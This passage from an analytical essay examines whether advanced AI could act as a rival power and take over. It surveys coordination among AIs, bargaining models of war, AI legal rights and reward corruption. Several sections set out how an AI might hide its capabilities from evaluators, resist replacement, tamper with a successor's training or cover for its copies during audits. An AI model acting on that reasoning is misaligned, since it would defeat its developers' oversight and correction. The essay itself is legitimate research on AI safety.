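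Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied by asking why the comparison should leave out the relative power of different biological species. It is a good question, because one species holds nearly all the power on Earth. But humans gained that power while fighting one another, so the example suggests that AIs might displace people and gives little reason to think that one AI, or a united group of them, would do it. Another commenter made much the same point by noting that Spain conquered the New World while squabbling with England. AIs could likewise take over people's resources and institutions while competing among themselves. That would be a disaster for people, but it would not require any AI to have a DSA at any stage.

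Barnett then considers the reasons people give for expecting AIs to unite. One is that they might coordinate so well that they merge into a single agent. He replies that the ability to coordinate comes in degrees and should improve gradually, so people would see AI power becoming more concentrated and could pull back if they disliked the results. He expects AIs to be only modestly better than humans at coordinating by the time people hand over control.

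A commenter objected that engineers already merge AI models by combining their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Barnett meant two agents becoming one that pursues a combination of their aims, and he doubts that combining weights reliably does this. The commenter then asked why current systems' inability to merge in that sense should be strong evidence about later ones, and it probably isn't.

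Byrnes argued against the idea that gradual change is manageable. People have known about the harms of climate change for decades without doing enough about it, and in January 2020 the United States was effectively banning tests for COVID-19 even though its harms were already visible. Byrnes expected dangerous AI to develop over a few years and people to waste most of that time.

The researcher Lukas Finnveden doubted that the change would be gradual. People hold most of the world's wealth and power, and they could keep them if they learned to align AI robustly. Powerful AI would probably help them learn to do so quickly. A misaligned AI that gained a large edge over people would therefore suspect that the edge was temporary, and might have to use it fast. It might also rely on surprise, which is hard to combine with long negotiations beforehand.

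Barnett answered that this treats the misaligned AIs as a single group allied against everybody else, which is the point in dispute. That is a fair reply to Finnveden's point about timing, since AIs could have reason to act quickly without having reason to join forces. But Finnveden also argued that AIs could share an interest. If they held a great deal of actual power but hardly any legal power, and expected their developers to replace them within a year or two, they would all gain from changing the rules before then, however much their other aims differed. Barnett agreed that this was a problem, and found the argument significantly stronger than the others for a sudden and violent takeover. He proposes giving AIs legal rights early enough to remove the grievance. He put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years or so at perhaps 10 percent.

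### Do copies share aims?

The most intuitive reason to expect AIs to act together is that many will be copies of one another. Barnett partly disputes this, because there will be several competing projects and developers adapt each model for different uses after its main training. A commenter who works as a machine-learning engineer expected the market to push toward fewer models, because training the best one costs billions of dollars and few customers will pay for the second best. So far, though, several companies have stayed close to the front. If ten companies each ran a million copies of their own model, and the copies cooperated only with others from the same company, each group would face nine others of the same size.

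Barnett adds that even exact copies of an AI may want different things, because their preferences could be indexical, meaning that they refer to whoever has them. Identical twins who each want to win the same race have the same preference in one sense, but only one of them can satisfy it. Two copies of an AI that each want their own project to succeed are in the same position, but two copies that each want as many paperclips as possible to exist are not, because neither cares which of them makes the paperclips. Whether copies unite therefore depends largely on whether their aims concern the world or themselves.

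The swarm behind Amodei's warning is some evidence against Barnett, because agents that cared only about their own success would not have sacrificed themselves for the group. But those agents shared a task, so their behaviour is weak evidence about copies that work for rival firms.

Some people also expect similar AIs to cooperate because, on certain theories of rational choice, an agent should choose as though it were choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. Copies would then cooperate without communicating. Barnett thinks this overlooks the main difficulty for large organisations, which is synchronising communication and effort without waste. A theory of choice doesn't solve that problem.

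AIs with different aims could form a temporary alliance to remove human control and quarrel over the results later. Each would then risk being shut out by the others, as Bostrom's human conspirators would. A weaker AI might therefore prefer the existing law to a world run by its stronger allies.

### Collective action without a government

Human states fight wars through governments, which AIs don't have. Goldstein replies that AIs could form a government, or fight without one. They could combine their preferences through online polls, pool money through digital banking and cryptocurrencies without any human government's help, and use cyberattacks to punish AIs that broke an agreement.

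He describes a series of steps by which cooperation might grow:

1. AIs act together on a small scale, for instance by striking at companies that employ AI workers.
2. They pool resources to produce things that benefit all of them, such as research on improving AI.
3. They adopt rules, such as voting, for making decisions as a group.
4. They pay for police forces to protect AIs from rogue people and rogue AIs, and these forces grow until they can resist a small state.
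5. They tax other AIs and back the taxes with force.

Very large corporations run by AIs might reach the same position by a shorter route. Even if AIs managed none of this, loosely organised ones could still wage a guerrilla war. Goldstein is especially concerned about states with weak political institutions, which are already prone to civil war. An AI victory there could produce the first AI state.

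Goldstein shows convincingly that collective action doesn't require AIs to merge or to be copies. But most of his steps would be hard to hide. People would notice a strike, and would presumably notice a police force before it was strong enough to fight a country. They would also have to let AIs hold money and own companies. To that extent, his account supports Barnett's expectation of visible, gradual change, unless AIs can take the steps in secret or within a few weeks. It also ends with a power that can compete with human states, which is far weaker than one that can dominate all of them.

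### Aims about the world that last

States want things such as territory and secure borders, often for generations. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, thinks the word "goal" misleads people into expecting the same of machines. Evolved creatures have drives that persist in every situation, along with a sense of self and a deep impulse to preserve it. The goals of AI systems are narrow and depend on context, and a language model does nothing when nobody is prompting it. Eric Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, likewise thinks people expect machines to have such wants because every earlier intelligence evolved, which has shaped their intuitions about intelligence itself.

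Both are right that intelligence doesn't automatically bring a drive to survive. But training could produce lasting aims without evolution. Which aims reward-based training tends to produce is a separate question. Boudry's example of an idle language model is also a poor guide to agents with a long task, such as those in the swarm.

Even an AI with aims in the world may not keep them for long. Some aims end with a conversation or a project, and developers replace whole models within months. Writers rarely mention that the comparison with a rising state fails here. China in 2040 will be recognisably the same state as in 2018, with many of the same interests, but next year's most capable AI may be a different model from this year's, with different aims. A steady rise in AI ability therefore need not be the rise of any one rival. A misaligned model might see its successor as a competitor, which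 would give it the reason to act early that Sotala described, unless it could pass on its aims by interfering with the successor's training.

### Doing without people

Dobbins and colleagues compare how well two rivals of the United States could withstand economic pressure. The Soviet Union was largely self-sufficient and traded little outside its own sphere of influence. Russia in 2017 got 47 percent of its export earnings from oil and gas, which left it exposed to sanctions and falling prices. AI systems are far more dependent on others than either country was, because people build their chips, run their power stations and repair their data centres. An AI that lost all human cooperation today would soon stop running.

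Goldstein's examples don't remove this dependence. Cryptocurrency lets AIs pool money without a government, but they would still have to spend it on electricity and hardware that people supply. Full independence would take automated mines, factories and power plants.

A rival could manage without full independence, however, if enough people kept supplying it, whether because they were on its side, feared it or didn't know what they were supporting. People might also depend on the AI by then, as Karnofsky pointed out, so cutting it off would harm them.

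### A rival that stops being a peer

Goldstein restricts his analysis to AI with roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little risk. Much stronger ones would make strategic models pointless, he says, because such models have "no application to humans who step on ant-hills". As the gap in power widens, the stronger side's losses from a conflict shrink towards zero. When the gap is that large, the stronger side doesn't need to consider the chance of defeat and has no reason to offer terms.

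An AI with a DSA would be well beyond this limit. It would also have no peer under RAND's definition, since a peer is a challenger strong enough to put the outcome in doubt. The takeover argument therefore needs AI to be a rival that watches its opponents, hides its aims and fears being caught while it gains power, and then to become so strong that its opponents no longer matter.

An AI could begin as an emerging rival and grow into a dominant power, so both descriptions can be true, but evidence about one stage doesn't carry over to the other. The history of wars, and the bargaining theory that political scientists have built on it, apply to the period when both sides can still hurt each other. Anyone who uses them to argue that AIs would rather make deals than fight has to explain why the deals would hold once one side no longer needed them. The comparison of humanity to an ant-hill applies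 to the later stage, and people who rely on it have to explain how the AI got through the years when it could still be switched off.

How much each stage matters depends on the speed of the takeoff. If AI went from human-level power to a DSA in a week, there would be almost no time for rivalry or politics. If it took ten years, the outcome could depend on treaties, laws and alliances made along the way. People would also have options during that time that no hegemon has had with a rival. Developers choose how to train an AI, and can study, alter or delete it while it is still weak. The United States did not choose how China's leaders were brought up, and it can't retrain them or inspect their thoughts.

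### AI as a set of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) presents the main alternative to the rival-power picture. It proposes that very advanced AI could take the form of "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform tasks for people. Together, the services could do anything a superintelligent agent could do, including develop new services, but no single service would need goals beyond its task.

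Drexler's main example is translation. A superb AI translator would benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its job would end once it had translated the text. Developers who optimised it for quality and low cost would push it to spend all its computation on the translation. Planning to acquire money or avoid being switched off would only make it slower and more expensive. Drexler concludes that instrumental convergence applies mainly to systems with open-ended goals about the indefinite future, and less to other systems, however intelligent they are.

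He applies the same reasoning to the intelligence explosion. Separate services could take over more and more of the tasks in AI research, such as proposing designs, running experiments and testing the results. Progress could then become extremely fast without any system rewriting itself. The whole network of laboratories, tools and people would improve, and no single agent would get far ahead of the rest.

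Drexler also doubts that competition would force people to give up control of strategy. In a battle or a financial market, speed matters so much that commanders and traders may let AI make tactical decisions despite the risk. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and usually allow more time, so people can take advice from an AI, check it and decide for themselves.

In *My agents are working. Are yours?*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, credited Drexler with foreseeing before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of interacting services. That is a fair description of how most people use AI, but other developments fit Drexler's theory less well. One general model now translates, writes software and plans projects, where a reader in 2019 might have expected three specialised systems. There is also an obvious market for agents with open-ended instructions.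 Somebody who wants to be richer would pay for an agent that could earn money on its own by any legal means it found, and a translation service wouldn't meet that need.

Drexler expects people to want some systems that plan and act in the world, and warns that advanced services could help bad actors or make dangerous agents easier to build. But he claims the services would come first. An agent that then tried to take over would face a world that already had superintelligent security services, so it might have no DSA. This depends on people building those defences in time, and on the services not colluding with the agent. Drexler holds that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt, which puts him close to Barnett on unity.

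### Telling a service from a rival

An AI that acted as a service would behave differently from one that acted as a rival, so observers could in principle find out which description fits a given system. A service stops when its task is done and uses no more computing power than the task needs, whereas a rival would keep acquiring access, money or hardware that nobody had asked it to get. If developers announced that they were about to replace it, a service would carry on as before, but a rival might copy itself elsewhere or tamper with its successor.

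Developers could test whether copies of a model share an aim of their own by asking one copy to look for faults in another's work. A copy that audited properly would report whatever it found. Copies with a shared aim might cover for each other, particularly when a report would lead to retraining. This would be even more worrying between copies working for competing companies, because no common employer or task could explain it.

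Such tests are much better at exposing a rival than at ruling one out, because a rival that was still weak would have reason to pose as a service. Whether a model is a service or a rival can also depend on its instructions. The same model might be a service when it translates a letter but behave much more like a rival when its owner tells it to run a business for a year and beat its competitors.

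## Whether a rival AI would fight or bargain

Even an AI that matched the rival-power picture in every respect might not try to take over. Matthew Barnett's second objection to the takeover argument is that an AI strong enough to conquer the world would usually do better to work, trade and compromise under the law, and become very rich that way, than to attack and seize everyone's property. War uses up resources the AI could have used for its goals, and an AI that isn't certain to win might lose everything. Under the decision rule given earlier, Barnett thinks the value of complying would be so high that few gambles would be better.

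Human weakness could also give an AI less reason to attack, because people who are easy to defeat pose little threat, so the AI would gain little by defeating them. AIs that own property might also want everyone's property to be secure. Modern societies don't confiscate the savings of people over 80, partly because everybody else would wonder who was next. An AI that expected newer models to overtake it might reason the same way. This comparison somewhat overstates the AI's reasons for restraint, since young people also protect the old because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves, while an AI wouldn't expect to become human.

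Steven Byrnes replied that the waste of war matters only in proportion to the prize. An AI that could eventually surround the sun with machines to collect its energy might consider a 50-year setback from war negligible. He also asked who would hold the weapons in Barnett's world of trade and law, since groups with armies have often decided to take what others own. Lukas Finnveden's point about timing also applies here. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next year would compare war with one year of lawful earnings, which is much less attractive than a lifetime of them.

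These replies show that war might be better for an AI than carrying on as before, but not that it would be better than every deal people could offer to prevent it.

### Why a deal should exist

Political scientists face the same problem with states. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, points out that both sides always lose something in a war, so both would be better off agreeing beforehand to the division the war would have produced. To explain a war between rational opponents, one has to identify what stopped them from agreeing.

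Suppose that an AI and humanity are in dispute over resources worth 100. The AI would win a war with probability 0.7, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost each side 10. On average, war is then worth

- 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to the AI, and
- 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to humanity.

The AI does better than war with any share above 60, and humanity does better if the AI's share is below 80, which leaves humanity more than 20. So both sides prefer any deal that gives the AI between 60 and 80. The range is 20 wide because war would destroy 20, which the two sides can divide between them if they don't fight.

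The calculation assumes, as discussed earlier, that each side acts as a single player. It also assumes that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake. An AI that valued every unit of resources equally, as Bostrom imagined, would still meet this second condition, because it would have no reason to prefer a gamble worth 60 on average to a certain 65.

Byrnes's point about the prize affects the terms of a deal more than whether one is possible. If the AI's losses from war were only 0.1 relative to what it stood to win, the range would run from 69.9 to 80, so the AI would hold out for more. If the AI were also 99 percent certain to win, it would accept nothing below 98.9, and humanity could keep 1.1 at most. In Fearon's model, even a very strong AI has a reason to make peace, but the terms it would accept get worse for people as it gets stronger.

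The two sides must also be able to divide what they are fighting over. Fearon doubts that indivisibility is often a serious obstacle, because opponents can usually add money or concessions on other issues, take turns, or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. But a lottery works only if the loser accepts the result, and Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really problems of commitment.

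### Disagreement about who would win

Goldstein uses the bargaining model to argue that war between AI and humanity is more likely than war between states usually is. One of the three causes he discusses is a failure of information. Suppose the AI puts its chance of victory at 0.8, while humanity puts the AI's chance at 0.4. The AI expects 80 − 10 = 70 from war and won't accept less. Humanity expects 60 − 10 = 50, so it won't let the AI have more than 50, and no deal satisfies both. With combined war costs of 20, a deal is possible only if the two estimates differ by no more than 20 percentage points, and here they differ by 40.

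Goldstein gives several reasons to expect humans and AIs to disagree widely about who would win a war. Tests measure what AI systems can do, but nobody knows how to turn a score into a chance of winning. Humans and AIs would have no earlier wars with each other to learn from. The fighting might be mostly digital, and biological weapons would not affect software. AIs and people might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

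He expects people in particular to be overconfident, because many of them think AI systems will never be more than obedient tools. Someone who thinks the AI has no chance of winning would concede at most 10 to avoid the damage of war. An AI with a real chance of only 0.3 would want at least 20, so even a fairly weak AI could end up in an unnecessary war.

Fearon argues that opponents may fail to settle the disagreement by comparing what they know, because each has a reason to mislead the other. If the AI's real chance of winning is 0.7 but it convinces humanity that it is 0.9, humanity would give up everything rather than fight. Knowing this, people would distrust any claim the AI made about its own strength.

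An AI could also have a reason to look weaker than it is. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) models an AI whose developers would halt it if they knew how capable it was. Suppose the AI values being allowed to continue at 100, and evaluators would catch it hiding its abilities 30 percent of the time. It gains by hiding them if the burden of doing so is less than 70 on the same scale. If highly capable systems are fairly rare, so that people are willing to let apparently weak ones continue, every highly capable system in the model hides its abilities, whether or not it is aligned. People could then not treat concealment as evidence of bad intentions, or a passed test as evidence of weakness. This makes bargaining harder, because people will underestimate how likely an AI that hides its strength would be to win a war.

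### Deals that a growing AI couldn't keep

Two sides that agree about who would win can still fight if one of them is getting stronger and can't commit to keeping the terms it accepts today. Goldstein calls this a power shift.

Suppose there are two rounds, each with resources worth 100, and a war in the first round settles who gets everything in both. The AI would win a war with probability 0.3 in the first round and 0.9 in the second, and each side would lose 10 by fighting in either round. If humanity fights in the first round, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If it waits, the AI can expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from a war in the second round, so humanity can keep at most 20 of that round's resources. Even if the AI gives up everything in the first round, humanity ends up with at most 120, so it does better to attack at once.

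An early war would leave both sides worse off than a peaceful deal. The AI can expect only 50 from the war, but if it promised to let humanity have 70 in each of the two rounds and kept its word, it would end up with 60 and humanity with 140. However, humanity knows that the AI would have no reason to keep the promise in the second round. An AI that expected humanity to attack for this reason might strike first.

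Slower growth would help. If the AI's chance rose only from 0.3 to 0.5, humanity could count on at least 40 in the second round, and a generous enough offer in the first would keep the peace. This is why Goldstein worries most about sudden jumps in ability and about AI systems that improve themselves. His example is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to prevent such a jump. He suggests capping how fast AI systems improve.

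Finnveden's misaligned AI would itself be the declining power, because its edge is temporary. Humans and the AI could therefore both expect their positions to weaken over time, which would give each a reason to act early.

Some deals would themselves shift power. If people let an AI improve itself a little, it becomes a little stronger and can ask for more. If an AI accepts an off-switch, it becomes weaker and has less to bargain with next time. Goldstein compares these disputes to the one over the Golan Heights in 1967, where whichever side held the high ground would gain a military advantage.

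People might also stop developing more powerful AI without fighting anyone, a choice Mohseni's model includes. In the model, people halt development when they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off than the present one, even if both sides could have gained from continuing. In one worked example, these wasteful halts occur in 65 percent of possible later situations if the AI doesn't care about people at all, and in 86 percent if it cares a fair amount, because the present arrangement is then better and people have more to lose. They disappear only when the AI is almost perfectly aligned. A binding commitment from the AI would also prevent them, but an AI that later became much cleverer than its enforcers might escape the commitment. Mohseni therefore recommends building any such commitment mechanism while people can still refuse to continue.

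### What would keep a war limited

Goldstein's remaining cause, missing focal points, has more to do with how destructive a war becomes than with whether it starts. Enemies often limit a war without ever negotiating, by stopping at a line that both can recognise, such as a coast or the use of nuclear weapons. These lines are called focal points. Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game in which the AI's payoff comes first:

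| | Humans limit the war | Humans fight a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **AI limits the war** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| **AI fights a total war** | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

The AI and humans both do best if they both keep the war limited. But if either side thinks there is less than an even chance that the other will hold back, it does better to fight a total war.

Human armies spare enemy civilians partly because they have civilians of their own. An AI may have no civilians or cities, so people could not offer to spare them in return for the safety of their own. Data centres may be in human cities, which would make it hard to attack one without hitting the other. A ban on biological weapons would protect people, but it would deprive the AI of a useful weapon and give it no protection it needed.

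To create the missing symmetry, Goldstein suggests giving AIs a physical territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city to a computing cluster. He also suggests varying AIs' designs to make it harder for them to act together, and giving them political rights in existing countries so that they don't identify with an AI state. An AI homeland would conflict with these last two proposals. It would give a war a natural boundary, but it would also give AIs the separate territory and common government that the rival-power picture assumes and that they now lack.

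### Theft, taxation and trade

The economist Henry Thompson starts from a more pessimistic position than Goldstein but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), he imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, so the superintelligence can either buy or steal it.

The superintelligence buys the zinc if governments can punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. Thompson then removes people's protections from the scenario one at a time.

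Suppose that no government can punish the superintelligence, but people can move to a rival superintelligence's territory. If it steals everything, they will leave and take their future production with them. It may therefore take only part of what they make, which Thompson calls skimming. For example, stealing everything might yield 100 units of zinc in the first year and 20 a year after that, while skimming yields 60 every year. The superintelligence should then skim if it values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's.

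Even if people have nowhere to go, a patient superintelligence would tax them and leave them enough to keep working, because people who lose everything they make will stop making much. Thompson compares it to an autocrat who protects a country in order to keep taxing it.

The bleakest case is a superintelligence that will deal with people only once and has no interest in their later output. People can respond by producing only what they need to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the superintelligence wants more, it has to pay them in advance. Paying in advance still requires some patience, because the superintelligence must wait for delivery. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't impose credible punishments, they can't escape, and the superintelligence is short-sighted.

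Thompson therefore warns against training AI systems to care only about the near future, which some researchers have proposed as a way to make them less interested in power. The warning applies mainly to systems already strong enough to take what they want immediately.

Thompson's results bear more on how a conqueror would treat its subjects than on whether it would conquer them. The superintelligence that taxes a trapped population already has a DSA and is using it. Its subjects may be alive and reasonably fed, but they are disempowered. Thompson accepts that the arrangement could amount to slavery, and argues only that a patient owner would avoid pointless cruelty.

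Thompson's cases in which no government can punish the superintelligence all depend on human output remaining valuable, too. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is better at everything can still gain by leaving some tasks to others. A superintelligence might leave zinc mining to people because it has better uses for its computing power. But it could also build simple machines to do the mining, and if those machines cost less than feeding people, it would no longer need the people. Thompson suggests that people could pay a self-sufficient superintelligence to stop harming them, but it's unclear what they could offer to something that needs nothing from them.

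### When peace leaves people worse off

Mohseni examines what happens as that need disappears. He tests the hope that humans and AI will go on benefiting each other, which biologists call mutualism. He compares peace with life before AI, whereas most writing on the subject compares it with war, and the two comparisons can give opposite answers. A bargain only has to leave each side better off than if bargaining failed. If failure would be terrible for people, they may accept a deal that leaves them much poorer than they were before AI.

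In the model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. Four quantities matter most:

- **Independence (θ)** is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people. At 0 it depends on them completely, and at 1 it doesn't need them at all.
- **Conflict cost to the AI (γ)** is what it would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most it could produce.
- **Conflict cost to humans (δ)** is the fraction of their welfare before AI that they would lose if bargaining failed.
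- **Alignment (α)** is the weight the AI puts on human welfare compared with its own goal, from 0 to 1.

AI also makes resources more productive in human hands, so people need fewer of them to maintain their standard of living. If resources become five times as productive, people can live as well as before with a fifth of them.

An AI with α = 0 gives people resources only to pay for their help or to avoid a conflict. Their help is worth 1 − θ of its output and avoiding a conflict is worth γ, so it would never give up more than

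1 − θ + γ

If people need a share of 0.2, the results look like this:

| Independence (θ) | Conflict cost to the AI (γ) | Limit on the human share | Could people be as well off as before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | No |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |

Against a fully independent AI that doesn't care about them, people can keep their old standard of living only if the AI would lose more than 20 percent of its output in a conflict. This gets harder as the AI grows. If people could destroy 30 units of output, that would be 30 percent of what an AI producing 100 units makes, but only 3 percent for one producing 1,000. But the share people need could shrink too. If AI made resources 50 times as productive, they would need only 2 percent, and being able to destroy 3 percent would be enough. The result therefore depends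 on whether the share people need falls faster than the share they can destroy. Mohseni expects the share they need to stop falling at some point, since people will always require some land, food and energy.

Comparative advantage implies that people add something to the AI's output, so θ is below 1, but the condition still requires what they add to be worth more than the share they need. Competition among Thompson's superintelligences could raise the human share to at most the full value of people's help, 1 − θ. At an independence of θ = 0.9, that value is 0.1, half of what people need in this example.

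People could also do badly while the AI still depends on them completely. Suppose the AI needs to leave them a 5 percent share to keep them working, they would lose 80 percent of their old welfare if bargaining failed, and the AI has nearly all the bargaining power. It would offer them the 5 percent. In Mohseni's model, with resources 5 times as productive, this gives people about 35 percent of the welfare they had before AI. They would accept, because refusing would leave them with 20 percent. Mohseni tried more than 16,000 combinations of assumptions. With an AI that didn't care about people, a mutually beneficial deal was possible in 62 percent of them, but the two sides reached one in only 37 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't probabilities, but they show how much bargaining power matters.

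If people can neither threaten the AI nor be useful to it, only its care for them, α, can protect them. An AI with an unlimited appetite for resources would have to care to an extreme degree. If it is fully independent and loses nothing in a conflict, and people need a share of 0.2, α has to be above roughly 0.76 when a unit of resources yields 10 units of the AI's goal, and above 0.997 when it yields 1,000. The exact numbers depend on how one measures the two kinds of value. If the AI's appetite is limited, the required α stays well below 1. Deals with systems that need few resources to be satisfied have to be considered separately.

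Care for people could also die out among competing AIs. Suppose aligned systems leave people 20 percent of their resources, misaligned systems leave nothing, and systems that keep more grow faster. Misaligned systems then spread unless their expected penalty is at least 20 percent of their resources. If monitors catch half of them and take half the resources of those they catch, the expected penalty is 25 percent, and misaligned systems die out. If monitors catch only 30 percent, the expected penalty is 15 percent, and they spread. When the monitors are AIs from the same population, the outcome can depend on the starting mix. In the 25 percent case, misaligned systems would take over once they made up more than a fifth of the population, because too few honest monitors would be left to keep the expected penalty above 20 percent.

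Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that AI will become more independent and harder to hurt as it becomes more capable. He also concedes part of Barnett's case. If an AI can get what it wants without touching anything people have, then δ is zero and people keep what they had. But an AI could take things from people without starting a war, by outbidding them for land and electricity while obeying every law that Barnett hopes it will respect.

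### Giving AI systems the right to trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) give a detailed defence of Barnett's proposal to bring AIs into the legal system. They argue that existing law makes conflict more likely because it treats AI systems as property. If a company finds that its system is only 40 percent aligned with the company's goals, it will want to replace the system with one that is 80 percent aligned, and the system will have reason to resist. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace.

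The two sides can't avoid conflict by signing a treaty not to destroy each other, because if one side broke it, the other wouldn't survive to enforce it. Threatening AIs with punishment doesn't help either when they already expect to be deleted. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough, since people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI grew more powerful.

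One proposal is to give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. An AI could then sell a cancer treatment in return for computing time to use as it liked. No single sale would be worth much compared with conquest, but there could be billions of them. Suppose that an attack would bring an AI 100 once, while trade brings it 10 a year, and that it values each year's gains at 95 percent of the previous year's. Trading indefinitely is then worth 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200, twice as much as attacking, so the AI chooses to trade. An AI with property also has something to lose, so fines and other penalties could deter it.

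One worry is that AIs would use these rights to grow powerful. Katja Grace has pointed out that an AI's owners collect the income it earns, but with these rights the AI could keep income for itself. Salib and Goldstein reply that the rights affect an AI's behaviour mainly by making peace more valuable to it. Finnveden also saw a danger that governments might tax or confiscate AIs' capital if AIs could own property but not vote, and came to hold more than 95 percent of all capital within a few years. AIs that foresaw this would have a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein think political rights are probably unnecessary, but without them AIs would have little protection against such a decision. Giving votes to systems that can copy themselves would also create problems.

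Salib and Goldstein limit the proposal to AI of roughly human-level power, as Goldstein does in analysing war. They write that the strongest systems "may simply not need anything from humans", but they expect comparative advantage to keep people useful for longer than most forecasts suggest. In the example above, if the value of trade with people fell from 10 a year to 2, trading indefinitely would be worth only 40, and attacking would be worth more. Mohseni objects that an AI's growing independence leads to this situation. Laws that still bound such an AI would protect people, but they would have to be enforced either by another AI, whose own attitude to people would then matter, or by a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

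## What an AI trained on a flawed reward would want

Bargaining works only with a party that wants something. Thompson's superintelligence wants zinc, and the AIs that Salib and Goldstein would allow to trade want computing time. The takeover argument also assumes a system with lasting aims for the world. But developers train AI systems with a reward signal, and it takes a further argument to show that this training produces lasting aims. One criticism of treating AI as a rival power is that a flawed reward may produce something different, such as a system that cheats on its tasks and has no plans beyond them. People would need to repair that system as a defective product, rather than defeat it or make peace with it.

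### Rewards that mislead

OpenAI's December 2016 post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* describes a well-known early example, a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them instead of completing the race.

Everitt and colleagues built a general model of such failures in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In their model, every state of the world has a true reward, which measures how good the state is, and an observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. The two can differ because the scoring program has a bug, someone has deceived the human supervisor, or the agent has hijacked the channel that carries the score. The model also covers misspecified rewards like the boat's,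 where the observed reward is a bad guide to what the designers wanted. The agent's task is to get a high true reward while seeing only the observed one.

Suppose a cleaning robot can spend its day in one of three rooms. A sensor scores how clean the room gets, but steam in the laundry room may make its scores inaccurate.

| Room | Reward the robot sees | True reward if the sensor works | True reward if steam fools the sensor |
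|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Hall | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Laundry | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The robot sees the same three numbers whether or not the sensor works, so it can't tell an excellent room from a worthless one with a false score. If it believes there is a 10 percent chance that steam is causing a false reading, the laundry is still worth 0.9 on average, so it should go there. It should prefer the hall only if it puts that chance above 20 percent. Going back to the laundry won't help it decide, because the sensor will read 1.0 every time.

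This makes corruption harder to deal with than noise. If the sensor read too high on some days and too low on others, the robot could average a hundred readings and get close to the truth. But averaging a hundred false readings of 1.0 still gives 1.0. Everitt and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which says roughly that no learning method can guarantee good results if there are no limits on how the reward might be corrupted.

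The solution is to let the robot learn about the laundry from somewhere else. The owner could inspect it in the evening and report back, or the robot could read descriptions of what a clean laundry looks like. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* compares several proposals for teaching values to machines and finds that the safest are those that let the machine learn about a state without being in it.

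A robot that stayed in the laundry all day would be useless but not dangerous, because nothing in the example gives it a reason to want the rest of the house.

### From a score to an aim

The model describes what an agent sees, not what a trained system comes to want. Suppose developers train a system to write software by rewarding it whenever its code passes a set of tests. Training strengthens whatever produces passing code, including tricks that fool the tests, and could result in very different systems.

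An AI trained on a flawed reward might become a reward-seeker, which aims for a high score on its current task. It writes good code when that is the easiest way to pass and cheats when cheating is easier. If the developers change how they score its work, it changes its behaviour as soon as it finds out.

Training might instead produce a system with some other aim that happened to go along with high scores. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward designers tend to mix their ends with their means. A company might reward an agent for making a profit and also for holding cash, because cash helps a firm survive. The agent could then learn to value cash for itself and keep accumulating it long after more cash had stopped being useful to anyone. This outcome would help the takeover argument most, because money, access and computing power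 are means to many human ends, and a system that valued them as ends would want power without having to work out that power is useful.

Training might instead produce a bundle of habits with no single aim. Such a system takes a shortcut whenever a problem resembles the ones where shortcuts worked in training. It has no general goal of scoring well and would not plan ways to raise its score. Boudry and Drexler, who think people are too ready to expect desires in machines, would presumably find this the most natural description of much current AI behaviour.

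All three systems could behave identically in training, and they could all cheat. So if a model cheats, that is evidence that its reward was flawed, but it doesn't by itself show which of the three systems the developers have made.

### Is reward what a trained system pursues?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alexander Turner, whose theorems about power came up earlier, disputed the common assumption that a sufficiently clever system trained by reward will simply want reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimizer would rather get the reward without the pizza than the pizza without the reward.

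Turner's argument rests on how training works. After each attempt, an algorithm adjusts the network to make whatever led to a high reward more likely next time. The reward shapes the network from outside, and the network need not contain any idea of reward. A child whose parents give her sweets for tidying her room might come to love sweets, but she might just become tidy. If a system never tampers with its score during training, the algorithm never reinforces tampering.

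Critics replied that this depends on the kind of training. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to "model-free" policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly without having the system predict the results of its actions. Other systems predict those results and choose the action with the best one. The game-playing program AlphaZero, for instance, searches future positions for those it predicts will lead to a win. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, credits the writer gwern with arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of training algorithms, and asks whether anyone has a proof either way.

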